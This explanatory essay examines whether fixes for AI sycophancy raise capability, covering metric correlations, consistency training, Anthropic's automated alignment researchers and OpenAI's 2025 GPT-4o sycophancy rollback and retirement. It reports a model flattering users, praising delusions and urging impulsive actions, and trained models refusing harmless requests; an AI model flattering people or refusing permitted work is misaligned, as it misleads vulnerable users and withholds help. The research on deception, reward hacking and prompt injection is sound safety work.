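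*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) comes closer to measuring all three quantities. Adding safety material to pre-training had little effect on standard capability test results, though some improved slightly. The paper's explanation is that the added data was high-quality synthetic text, from which the model learned efficiently. These improvements may therefore have had nothing to do with the text being about safety. Under ordinary sampling, the model also complied with harmless requests slightly more often when the safety material came early in pre-training. Compliance is only one part of usefulness, but capability tests would not have detected this change.

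Metrics and methods can combine in four ways:

| | The method also raises capability | The method leaves capability about the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The metric rises with capability** | Answers people prefer, improved by rewarding better code and summaries | Anomaly detection, improved without much change in accuracy |
| **The metric does not rise with capability** | Sycophancy on opinion questions, improved by general training in reasoning | Calibration error, improved by rescaling the model's confidence |

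The sycophancy example is hypothetical. The top row draws on Hendrycks and Mazeika, who point out that people prefer smarter models, so training a model on people's preferences across many tasks tends to make it more capable. Anomaly detection means noticing inputs unlike those a model saw in training. Among ordinary image classifiers, the more accurate ones also detected anomalies better, but Hendrycks and Mazeika show that methods can improve detection without substantially raising accuracy. Someone who judged work on these methods only by the metric's correlation with accuracy would have dismissed it as capability research.

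Any of the four combinations could also make a product more useful. A hospital might pay more for a diagnostic model whose confidence scores it can rely on, even though rescaling those scores changes none of the diagnoses.

### How the Brier score can be both correlated and informative

Calibration offers a real example of a metric that tracks capability across models but can still measure a method fairly. The Brier score, with its 95.5% correlation with accuracy, averages the squared gap between a model's confidence and what turned out to be true, so a lower score is better. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the score splits into two parts:

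Brier score = E[(*p*(*c*) − *c*)²] + E[*p*(*c*)(1 − *p*(*c*))]

Here *c* is the model's confidence in an answer, *p*(*c*) is the share of answers at that confidence that are right, and E is the average over all answers. The term before the plus sign is calibration error, which is zero when the model is right exactly as often as its confidence implies. The term after it is refinement, which shrinks as the answers at each confidence level become almost all right or almost all wrong, so it is small for a highly accurate model.

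A weak model could always be 90% confident but right only 70% of the time, while a strong model could always be 75% confident but right 95% of the time. A developer could then correct the weak model's confidence by rescaling it to 70%, without changing its answers.

| Model | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, before the fix | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Weak, after the fix | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
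| Strong | 0.04 | 0.0475 | 0.0875 |

The strong model has by far the best Brier score, although its confidence is off by 20 percentage points and the repaired weak model's is exactly right. Someone ranking the models by Brier score would mistake the strong model's accuracy for good calibration. But the refinement term is the same for the weak model and its repaired version, so the whole improvement of 0.04 between them comes from calibration, regardless of the correlation across models. This would no longer hold if the fix involved retraining that made the model more accurate, so researchers would need to report accuracy as well.

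Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model, but they doubt that people will stick to such comparisons. In early research on image models' resistance to blur, noise and other corruption, some metrics controlled for capability, but later work moved towards metrics that did not. They argue that once a score is popular, there is strong pressure to raise it by building a better model. They prefer a metric that excludes capability by design. Root mean squared calibration error does this because it is the square root of the Brier score's calibration term alone.

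That is a good reason to choose one metric over another for a public leaderboard, but it doesn't justify discarding a careful before-and-after result just because the score tracks capability.

Other safety scores also mix safety with capability. One question in BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, describes a man and a woman who go to the gym together and asks which one is strong, though the passage does not say. A model may pick the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. A fix that raised BBQ accuracy might have reduced bias or improved reasoning, and only further tests on the same model could show which. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) reports a similar split among eight agents that operate phones, with general capability having a correlation of 0.906 with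 one of its measures and only 0.239 with its conditional safety score.

### When success changes the correlation

Ren and colleagues recommend judging a new safety technique partly by how closely it ties safety to scale. If a technique works better as models grow, the investment that makes future models more capable would also make them safer, and safety researchers could turn to something else, whereas a technique that fixes one model has to be repeated for the next. *The Sweet Lesson*, a later forum post, likewise argues that solutions to AI safety should improve with computing power. One of its examples is deliberative alignment, which uses a model's written reasoning so that more computing time while it answers can make it safer.

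In terms of the equation, the benefit of targeted work would grow with capability. Return to the six models with no targeted work, whose scores fall from 65 to 40. Suppose that every developer adopts a technique that adds eight points for each unit of the model's capability. The equation becomes:

*S* = 70 − 5*C* + 8*C* = 70 + 3*C*

The scores now rise from 73 to 88, and the correlation changes from −1 to +1. By Ren and colleagues' standard, the metric has become liable to safetywashing, but the correlation changed because a safety technique worked. In untreated models, greater capability would still lower the score as much as before.

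They advise researchers to look for properties that scaling does not improve and then find techniques that make scaling improve them. Adamk hoped for training recipes that would eventually do this for every safety property. The advice is consistent, but it makes a high correlation ambiguous. The property may never have been distinct from capability, or safety researchers may have solved it so well that every larger model inherits the solution.

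The same ambiguity affects the sycophancy tests with an answer key, on which more capable models have recently done better. Those models may resist a user's false claim because they reason better, because their developers trained them against sycophancy, or because that training works better on a stronger model. Any of these could produce the correlation, so to tell them apart, researchers have to change the training of a single model and measure what happens to its other abilities.

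## What fixes for sycophancy do to capability

Most fixes for sycophancy are meant to stop the user's beliefs from influencing the model's answers, without changing the model's other behaviour.

### Training a model to ignore the user's opinion

Wei and colleagues found that sycophancy grew with size in Google's PaLM models, and in 2023 they published an early fix. They used templates to generate conversations in which a user's opinion about a claim has no bearing on whether it is true. They then trained the model to give the true answer whatever the user said. They kept only claims that the model judged correctly when no opinion was present. The training therefore taught it few new facts, so there was little reason to expect a large effect on tests of knowledge.

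In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) used the data to train a newer open-weight chat model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and it became more sycophantic. Their comparison may have been unfair to the older data, because they used training settings they had tuned for their own data. Their test conversations also mostly involved a user rejecting an answer the model had already given, rather than stating an opinion at the start.

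Consistency training does not need correct answers at all. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, illustrate it with a user who asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. The researcher records the model's answer to this neutral prompt, which should be 7. The researcher then rewrites the prompt so that the user says they think the answer is 14, and trains the model to answer as it did before. This minimises the loss

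*L* = −Σ log *π*(*y* | *x*)

Here *y* is the model's answer to the neutral prompt, and *π*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that it gives the same answer to a prompt *x* containing the user's opinion. The sum covers all such prompts. The loss is small when the opinion doesn't change the model's answer.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this with a version that works on activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. This version trains the model to make its activations on the opinionated prompt, *h*(*x*), match those on the neutral prompt, *h*(*x*₀), by minimising the distance between them:

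*L* = ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*₀)‖

Training on outputs and training on activations reduced sycophancy by similar amounts, according to *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026). Training on outputs protected better against jailbreaks, but training on activations barely changed how often the model refused harmless requests.

According to a research proposal reproduced by Chen and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, avoided sycophancy about 62% of the time after training with the output version, up from 48.9%, and its MMLU score hardly changed. Capability suffered when the training answers were old ones that the model had not written itself.

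A model that imitates its own answers stays close to what it could already do, which probably explains the difference. This also means it has little capability to gain. At best, it learns to answer as well when a user suggests a wrong answer as it already does without the suggestion. Ordinary capability tests contain no such suggestions, so its scores on them should barely change.

Consistency training can also preserve a fault, and Africa and Mani show that it can worsen misalignment a model already has. For example, if a model praises the left-handed scissors shop even when asked neutrally, the training will treat that praise as the correct answer.

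How well the method seems to work depends on the test. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) compared both versions on five models. For biases not covered in training, the activation version cut their influence to 4% of its original level, and the output version only to 78%. On the opinion questions by Perez and colleagues, where a rate of 50% means no sycophancy, the two versions did about equally well, lowering the rate from 90% to 80% and 78%.

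### What careless training can do

Zhang and colleagues built A3, an AI agent that fixes a model's bad behaviour given a single example of it. The agent writes similar conversations that might trigger the behaviour, then fine-tunes the model on better responses. For sycophancy, it also writes conversations in which the user is right and the model should change its answer, so that the model doesn't learn to object to everything.

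A3 adjusts its training settings after each attempt and mixes in ordinary training examples so that the model keeps its other skills. On an outside benchmark, it lowered Qwen's sycophancy rate from 68.0% to 42.0%. The model's score went from 52.9% to 52.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 31.5% to 33.5% on GPQA. Both changes were within the margin of error, so A3 had no clear effect on capability.

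Llama-3.1-8B was much easier to damage. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on a simple mix of the same kind of data, with settings they had chosen for Qwen, its MMLU-Pro score fell from 46% to 12%. A3 avoided this collapse by giving 85% of the training to ordinary examples, but it reduced the rate of sycophantic failures by only just over two percentage points. Spillover therefore depends on the model and the settings as well as the method. Zhang and colleagues suggest mixing safety examples into general training from the start, instead of adding them to a finished chat model.

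### Anthropic's automated researchers

The largest set of such experiments comes from a study by Chen and colleagues, which Anthropic published in August 2026. They gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment failures to fix, one at a time, in small open-weight models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, saw the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents could not use test data or copy answers from a stronger model.

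Chen and colleagues measured success by the share of "headroom" that a method closed on each benchmark, *b*:

closed(*b*) = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained model's score and the optimum is a perfect score, so a model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half of its headroom. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and a method's overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of headroom it closed on them (for three benchmarks, the cube root of the product of the shares). A method therefore scored zero overall if it left any single benchmark unimproved.

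The researchers kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents. For sycophancy, the held-out test used longer conversations where the user starts from a false assumption. For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out test. The researchers also checked the methods on larger models and with Petri, a tool that has one AI model try to provoke bad behaviour from another.

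Every method also had to pass a capability gate of 300 MMLU questions, 200 GSM8K problems, and 200 IFEval prompts. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required format. The table shows the best methods. Instruction-following fell in all ten failures, and the last column gives the size of the drop where Chen and colleagues report it.

| Failure | Model | Headroom closed | Stated capability drop, in points |
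|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the goal) | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% | GSM8K, 10.0 |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 82% | IFEval, 9.5–12.0 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% | IFEval, 9.5–12.0 |
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | 67% | IFEval, 9.5–12.0 |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60% | GSM8K, 5.0 |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 57% | IFEval, 9.5–12.0 |
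| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | – |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | IFEval, 9.5–12.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39% | – |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% | – |

Sycophancy was the hardest of the ten to fix. Even the 26% may be slightly too favorable, because it is the best of more than 200 attempts and the scores are noisy.

Almost all of the sycophancy methods (98%) trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents' main improvement was a way of getting better answers to train on, which Anthropic describes in its summary of the study. They used activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it writes:

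*h*′ = *h* − *αv*

Here *v* is a direction in the activations associated with sycophancy, and *α* sets how strongly to steer away from it. The agents then train the ordinary model to imitate the steered model.

Chen and colleagues reran the sycophancy experiment with some techniques forbidden, to find out which ones mattered:

| What the agents could use | Headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on unmodified public data | 6.0% |
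| Supervised fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus matching a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Any permitted technique | 26.4% |

Freedom to choose the data made little difference. The large improvement came from matching a frozen copy of the model. Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model one answer to copy, but this technique has it match the copy's probabilities for every possible next word. It does so by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities, *p*, is from another, *q*:

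*D* = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

Steering the teacher probably accounts for much of the remaining improvement. But each row of the table is a single run, so small differences, such as 4.5% versus 6.0%, may be due to chance.

The improvement varied by type of sycophancy. The best method closed 67.7% of the headroom on a test of feedback on users' work and 33.3% on a test of moral disputes. If the overall 26.4% is the geometric mean of three benchmarks, it closed only about 8% on the third, which covers factual answers. So the fix made the least progress on the kind of test where more capable models tend to do better, and a gain in knowledge is unlikely to explain its success.

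A high score on these benchmarks did not always mean a large change in behaviour. In another run, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel. The best method closed 34% of the headroom on sycophancy, compared with 23% for the ordinary run at that stage. But in the Petri audits it did worse than the ordinary method and only slightly better than the untrained model.

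### Whether capability was preserved

Anthropic's summary says the agents found fixes for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities". The paper's abstract first described the methods as preserving general capability. A revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), describes them as "largely preserving" it. The revised wording fits the evidence better because IFEval scores fell for all ten failures, although MMLU scores were flat or higher for eight and GSM8K scores for seven.

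The gate allowed these drops because it was designed to catch only severe damage. It rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any capability test lay entirely below the untrained model's. For example, if a model follows 70% of 200 instructions before training and 58% afterwards, the confidence intervals are roughly 64–76% and 51–65%. They overlap slightly, so the method passes despite the 12-point drop. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the gate generally misses drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

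IFEval scores fell in all ten results, though no single drop was large enough to rule out chance. If training had no effect on instruction-following, the score would fall about half the time, and ten out of ten falls would happen about once in a thousand tries. The real odds are less extreme because the ten results are not independent: they use the same prompts, and several start from the same model. Even so, a small real loss is a more likely explanation than chance.

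Chen and colleagues could have run a more sensitive test on the same data. Both versions of a model answered the same 200 prompts, so the researchers could have counted how many only the old version got right and how many only the new version did. Comparing two separate confidence intervals ignores how the versions differed on each prompt.

Fixes for deception and sycophancy teach a model to disregard some of what the user has written, which might make it worse at following instructions. In its write-up of the best deception method, an agent warned that the model might learn to disregard all added text, including a legitimate request for a certain format. It therefore included examples in which the model should obey such requests. It also trained only the model's attention layers, which control how information moves between words, and left alone the layers thought to store facts. Restricting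 a fix to the components that seem responsible is a common way to limit side effects, but instruction-following still fell by about ten points.

The capability check also ruled out work by human researchers. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each idea but could not revise it after seeing results. The only idea for power seeking would have closed 23% of the headroom, but it failed the check and so counted as zero. The best idea for sycophancy passed and closed 12%.

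### A correlation nobody has published

The study could measure method-level decorrelation much more directly. The agents proposed 1,601 methods, and an evaluator ran both safety and capability tests on the models they submitted. For each failure, researchers could calculate the correlation between Δ*S*, a method's effect on safety, and Δ*C*, its effect on capability. A positive correlation would mean that methods that improve safety more also tend to make the model more capable, while a negative one would point to a trade-off. The calculation would have to include the methods that failed the gate, since leaving them out would hide the worst damage.

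Chen and colleagues report how safety scores relate to method complexity and the amount of training data, but not how they relate to the change in capability. Among their ten best methods, the five with IFEval drops of 9.5 to 12.0 points closed 65% of the headroom on average, and the other five closed 52%. That fits a trade-off, but the results cover different failures in different models, and ten are too few to show much.

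Two longer runs provide better evidence of a trade-off. In one, agents spent a week trying to fix ten failures at once in GLM-4-32B, a larger open-weight model. An added check tested whether the model refused more harmless requests than before. The best submission to pass every check closed 16.7% of the headroom on sycophancy and delusion. Another closed 64.5% but was rejected because it refused too much. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections in that run. In a parallel run on Qwen2.5-72B, the four submissions with the highest raw safety scores refused too much and had also become worse at school mathematics. If the agents had been improving safety by making models more capable, these submissions should have been better at mathematics.

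Chen and colleagues also tested the approach on a model close to the frontier. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap across ten failures, while the released Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

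It seems unlikely that so few examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, made a model of that size much more capable. But Chen and colleagues do not report capability scores for this experiment, so the effect on capability is unknown. They also did not test whether extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks would undo some of the improvement.

### An instruction to be accurate

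The easiest fix is a system prompt instruction telling the model to put accuracy first. This doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't add knowledge, though it can change how the model uses the knowledge already in its weights.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight recent models. Another AI model played a user who pressed for agreement over five messages, adapting to each reply. An AI judge then scored the conversation for sycophancy and, separately, for whether the assistant had acknowledged the user's feelings and circumstances without distorting them. The judge agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

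The accuracy prompt greatly reduced sycophancy in all eight models. Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 27.4% to 3.1%. But the models also became colder. On 110 scenarios designed to test how they treated the user, all eight failed more often, and the increase was statistically significant for five. Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 0.9% to 15.5%. Across all 500 scenarios, the increase was significant for seven models.

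A user might tell the assistant that friends humiliated them for believing the Earth is flat. A sycophantic assistant would agree that it is flat. An assistant given the accuracy prompt is more likely to explain the physics and ignore the humiliation. A benchmark that measured only sycophancy would give this response full marks, and so would a test of scientific knowledge.

Most of this loss was avoidable. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote a balanced prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, and tried it on four of the models. Gemini's sycophancy rate fell to 24.9%, and it failed to acknowledge the user properly in only one of the 110 scenarios. The accuracy prompt still reduced sycophancy more than the balanced one did in all four models. The researchers also tuned the balanced prompt against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

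Pushing a model towards warmth can make it more sycophantic, as in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment with scoring instructions that emphasised supportiveness. Tone and sycophancy seem to affect each other, although a developer can partly separate them.

### Whether these fixes are capability work

Fixes for sycophancy mostly do not improve capability, as measured by tests of knowledge and reasoning. The clearest evidence is A3's result on Qwen, where sycophancy fell by 26 points with no measurable change on either capability test. In the other experiments, the main side effects were worse instruction-following, less willingness to help with harmless requests, and a worse tone. These affect a model's usefulness more than its knowledge, although following instructions is also a skill.

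The evidence that fixes for sycophancy don't raise capability is weaker than the evidence that they don't make it collapse. Chen and colleagues' gate tested only for damage, so a method could have added five points to MMLU and still passed. They report that MMLU was "flat or higher" on most failures but don't give the size of any rise. They also compared each trained model with an untrained one, rather than with one that had received the same amount of ordinary training.

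Building better automated researchers could speed up capability research, even if the sycophancy fixes they produce add nothing to a model's capability. The agents that found these fixes improve whatever benchmarks human researchers choose, and the same loop of proposing, training and scoring could work on mathematics or programming.

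## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its rollback

Experiments on fixes for sycophancy show how the fixes change a model, but not why a company would pay for them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that accidentally made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic, and then lowered its sycophancy again. The case is unusually well documented. OpenAI published a short explanation on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a later New York Times article, gives an inside account based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

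### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality".

Users complained almost at once. VentureBeat (2025) describes a Reddit user who proposed selling excrement on a stick as a joke gift. ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000. Another user pretended to have paranoid delusions, and the model praised their clarity and self-trust.

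OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving acceptably. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced the worst effects. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Neither of these emergency fixes needed a new training method.

### How the training produced flattery

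The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback and of ChatGPT's memory of the user, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that training rates each response by combining a score from the primary signal, *P*, with a score from user ratings, *U*:

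*R* = (1 − *w*)*P* + *wU*

Here *w* is the weight on user ratings. Asked about the left-handed scissors shop, the model could give an honest response (*P* = 8, *U* = 4) or a flattering one (*P* = 6, *U* = 9). Two separate changes to the training each raise *w* by 0.05:

| | *w* | Honest response | Flattering response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.20 | 7.20 | 6.60 |
| With either change alone | 0.25 | 7.00 | 6.75 |
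| With both changes | 0.30 | 6.80 | 6.90 |

The honest response still gets the higher rating under either change alone, but the flattering response gets it when both are in place. A team that checked the changes one at a time might therefore approve both.

OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and gave no actual weights. It had also seen stored memories worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that they did so broadly. The other accounts agree on the main cause. OpenAI's 29 April explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much attention to "short-term feedback". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams at OpenAI found they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked.

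In this update, the wish to please users made the model more sycophantic, although nobody seems to have intended that. The motive need not have been commercial. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so a laboratory with no paying customers might have added the same feedback signal and made the same mistake.

### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of people who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy. The company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already included a rule against flattering users. But OpenAI had not turned either into a test that could stop a release.

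Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers, and released the update because users had liked it. It later described the decision as "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries add detail about what "liked" meant. OpenAI's engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. One of these, which staff called HH, stood out in the A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate people in extravagant language.

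The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the release was less of an oversight than OpenAI's post suggests.

The daily return rate is the best evidence of commercial pressure in the episode. OpenAI's post lists "usage patterns" among its A/B measures but does not mention that people returned to HH more often. A company that wants to grow has an obvious interest in that number. OpenAI's spokesperson gave the Times a more generous explanation, that people return because they find ChatGPT useful. The same person can return both for useful advice and for enjoyable praise, and the return rate does not separate the two.

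### What OpenAI promised

The post of 2 May committed OpenAI to several changes in how it releases models:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results looked good.
- It would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model in an early "alpha" phase.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests.
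- It would check more thoroughly whether models followed the Model Spec.
- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

The most important of these promises is to block a release even if users like it, because keeping that promise could hurt the company. The 29 April post had proposed a milder remedy, collecting feedback in a way that gave heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction". That should help when people come to regret the advice they were given, but not when they never connect a loss to that advice.

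### Separating the causes

Changes in capability explain neither the flattery nor the decision to withdraw HH. All the final candidates had scored well on tests of intelligence, and OpenAI traced the flattery to its reward signals.

Capability did limit how far OpenAI rolled the model back, however. The company returned only to a version from late March, which staff called GG. OpenAI said that GG gave "more balanced responses", but it was one of the last couple of updates that Altman had complained were "too sycophant-y and annoying". To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, also describes the March version as sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding.

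Nothing here suggests that GG's better mathematics caused its flattery. GG happened to have both, and the quickest way to remove the flattery would also have removed the gains. New training might have separated the two, but it would have taken longer than a weekend. Even so, OpenAI had to choose between lower sycophancy and higher capability, and it chose higher capability.

Users complained publicly before the rollback, and OpenAI was monitoring user feedback, among other things, that weekend. None of the accounts mentions cancelled subscriptions or falling use, so it is an inference that the company acted to avoid losing customers. In the A/B tests, people had returned to HH more often, which gave OpenAI a reason to keep it if short-term usage was all that mattered. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the objections came from OpenAI's "most vocal users", who may not have been typical.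 OpenAI could still have had a commercial reason to withdraw HH if it feared for its reputation.

OpenAI also cites people's welfare as a reason for the rollback. In its post of 2 May, it says that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and it links this behaviour to mental health risks and emotional over-reliance. It also says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. OpenAI published these reasons after the rollback, so they do not establish what mattered most when it made the decision that Sunday.

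OpenAI opposed sycophancy before the April 2025 update. Its Model Spec, as quoted in Fortune, rules it out because it "erodes trust". Trust is valuable to the business as well as to its users, so this principle does not separate OpenAI's ethical reasons from its commercial ones. The episode shows only that user approval helped cause the fault, complaints helped expose it, and OpenAI had both commercial and ethical reasons to fix it.

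Complaints can only correct flattery that people notice. During the episode, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argued in a post quoted by VentureBeat that people were talking about GPT-4o because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". He expected later systems to flatter more skilfully. A model that praised people slightly less might have kept its higher return rate without drawing complaints.

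### What changed with GPT-5

GPT-5, OpenAI's next main model, was the first for which the company published sycophancy scores. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model on 7 August, OpenAI collected responses to conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, scored each for sycophancy, and used the scores as a reward signal in training. Unlike the April rollback, this work targeted sycophancy specifically.

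| Model | Sycophancy score on fixed prompts (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 |
| gpt-5-main, the fast model | 0.052 |
| gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model | 0.040 |

The sycophancy score fell by about 64% between GPT-4o and gpt-5-main, which OpenAI presents as GPT-4o's successor. Accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, rose only from 44% to 46%. The reasoning model reached 55% on SimpleQA, but its sycophancy score was only slightly lower than gpt-5-main's. This suggests that the training against sycophancy mattered more than extra knowledge. The evidence is weak because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways and OpenAI did not publish results for a version without that training.

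Training a model to improve a score usually improves that score, so results from live use are more informative. In early A/B tests, OpenAI found that sycophancy was 69% lower in gpt-5-main's responses than in GPT-4o's for free users, and 75% lower for paying users. The forum post *GPT-5s Are Alive* describes the drop in blatant flattery as a large improvement, but warns that in the longer term models may learn forms of sycophancy that people do not recognise if developers penalise only what they can detect. Measurements in live use would also miss those forms if they relied on the same judgements as the training.

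OpenAI did this work after a public embarrassment, so outside pressure probably helped reduce sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that sycophancy tests were already in development in April and that the episode made them urgent. Outside pressure may therefore have affected when OpenAI did the work more than whether it did the work at all.

### The dispute over withdrawing GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested that the new model was colder, and some felt they had lost a friend. Within days Altman promised to keep GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes his Reddit post in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*: "ok, we hear you all on 4o." Altman added that OpenAI would watch how many people used the model before deciding when to retire it.

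AI companies had not prepared for users to become this attached to a model. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* notes that they had mostly thought about new models in terms of benchmark scores, not as replacements for something people relied on for work or companionship. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4o on benchmarks but was less useful to these users.

Commercial pressure favoured the more sycophantic model in this case, since OpenAI restored it for paying users. Those users may not have been paying for sycophancy, though. When it announced the model's retirement, OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move creative work elsewhere and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". Pulipaka and colleagues' experiments with prompts suggest that developers can keep much of a model's warmth while reducing its sycophancy. The protest shows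 that people valued a sycophantic model, but not which of its qualities they valued. Experiments on user preferences are better suited to finding that out.

That autumn OpenAI was under pressure both to make ChatGPT safer and to attract more users. On 3 October it updated the default model to respond better to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the work, done with more than 170 mental health experts, reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. The same month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". Four employees told the Times he had written that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. One goal in a memo linked to the announcement was to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

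In mid-October Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and that ChatGPT could therefore act more like a friend again. Customers could choose a personality such as "friendly" or "candid". Choosing a tone does not require the model to endorse false beliefs. But Turley's message linked the safer behaviour to weak growth, so making the model safer had a perceived commercial cost.

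Competition intensified in December. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Altman's 1 December memo to staff put improving ChatGPT ahead of advertising and AI agents. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting that he wanted "better use of user signals". Altman also wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena, a public leaderboard where people choose between two models' answers to the same prompt.

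Tangermann expects this to make models more sycophantic. The passages he quotes from the memo contain no request for that, and OpenAI could use the ratings alongside a penalty for flattery. Still, the company had blamed the same kind of signal for the failure in April. The memo is evidence of an incentive, but only measuring later models could show whether that incentive had an effect.

### Retirement and lawsuits

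On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, although developers could still use it through the API. OpenAI explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 offered the warmth and support for creative work that GPT-4o's admirers had asked for.

People briefed on the decision told the Journal that another reason was that OpenAI found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm. In October, Altman had publicly acknowledged that the model was harming some users but promised to keep it available to paying adults for the time being.

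The 0.1% figure is a poor measure of how popular GPT-4o would have been if everyone could use it, because the model was open only to people who paid at least $20 a month, and they had to select it from a menu for every new conversation. Estimates of how many people still used it ranged from about 100,000 to several hundred thousand a day. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against its retirement. Employees told the Journal that people inside the company credited GPT-4o with helping to greatly increase ChatGPT's daily users in 2024 and 2025, though this does not show how much of the growth came from flattery.

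By the time OpenAI retired the model, keeping it carried legal risks. In November 2025 the company faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. By early February 2026 a California judge had consolidated 13 cases, in which plaintiffs linked ChatGPT to suicides, attempted suicides, mental breakdowns and at least one killing. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more on 16 October. Victims' lawyers and support groups allege that GPT-4o put engagement and long conversations ahead of safety. The Times had separately found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

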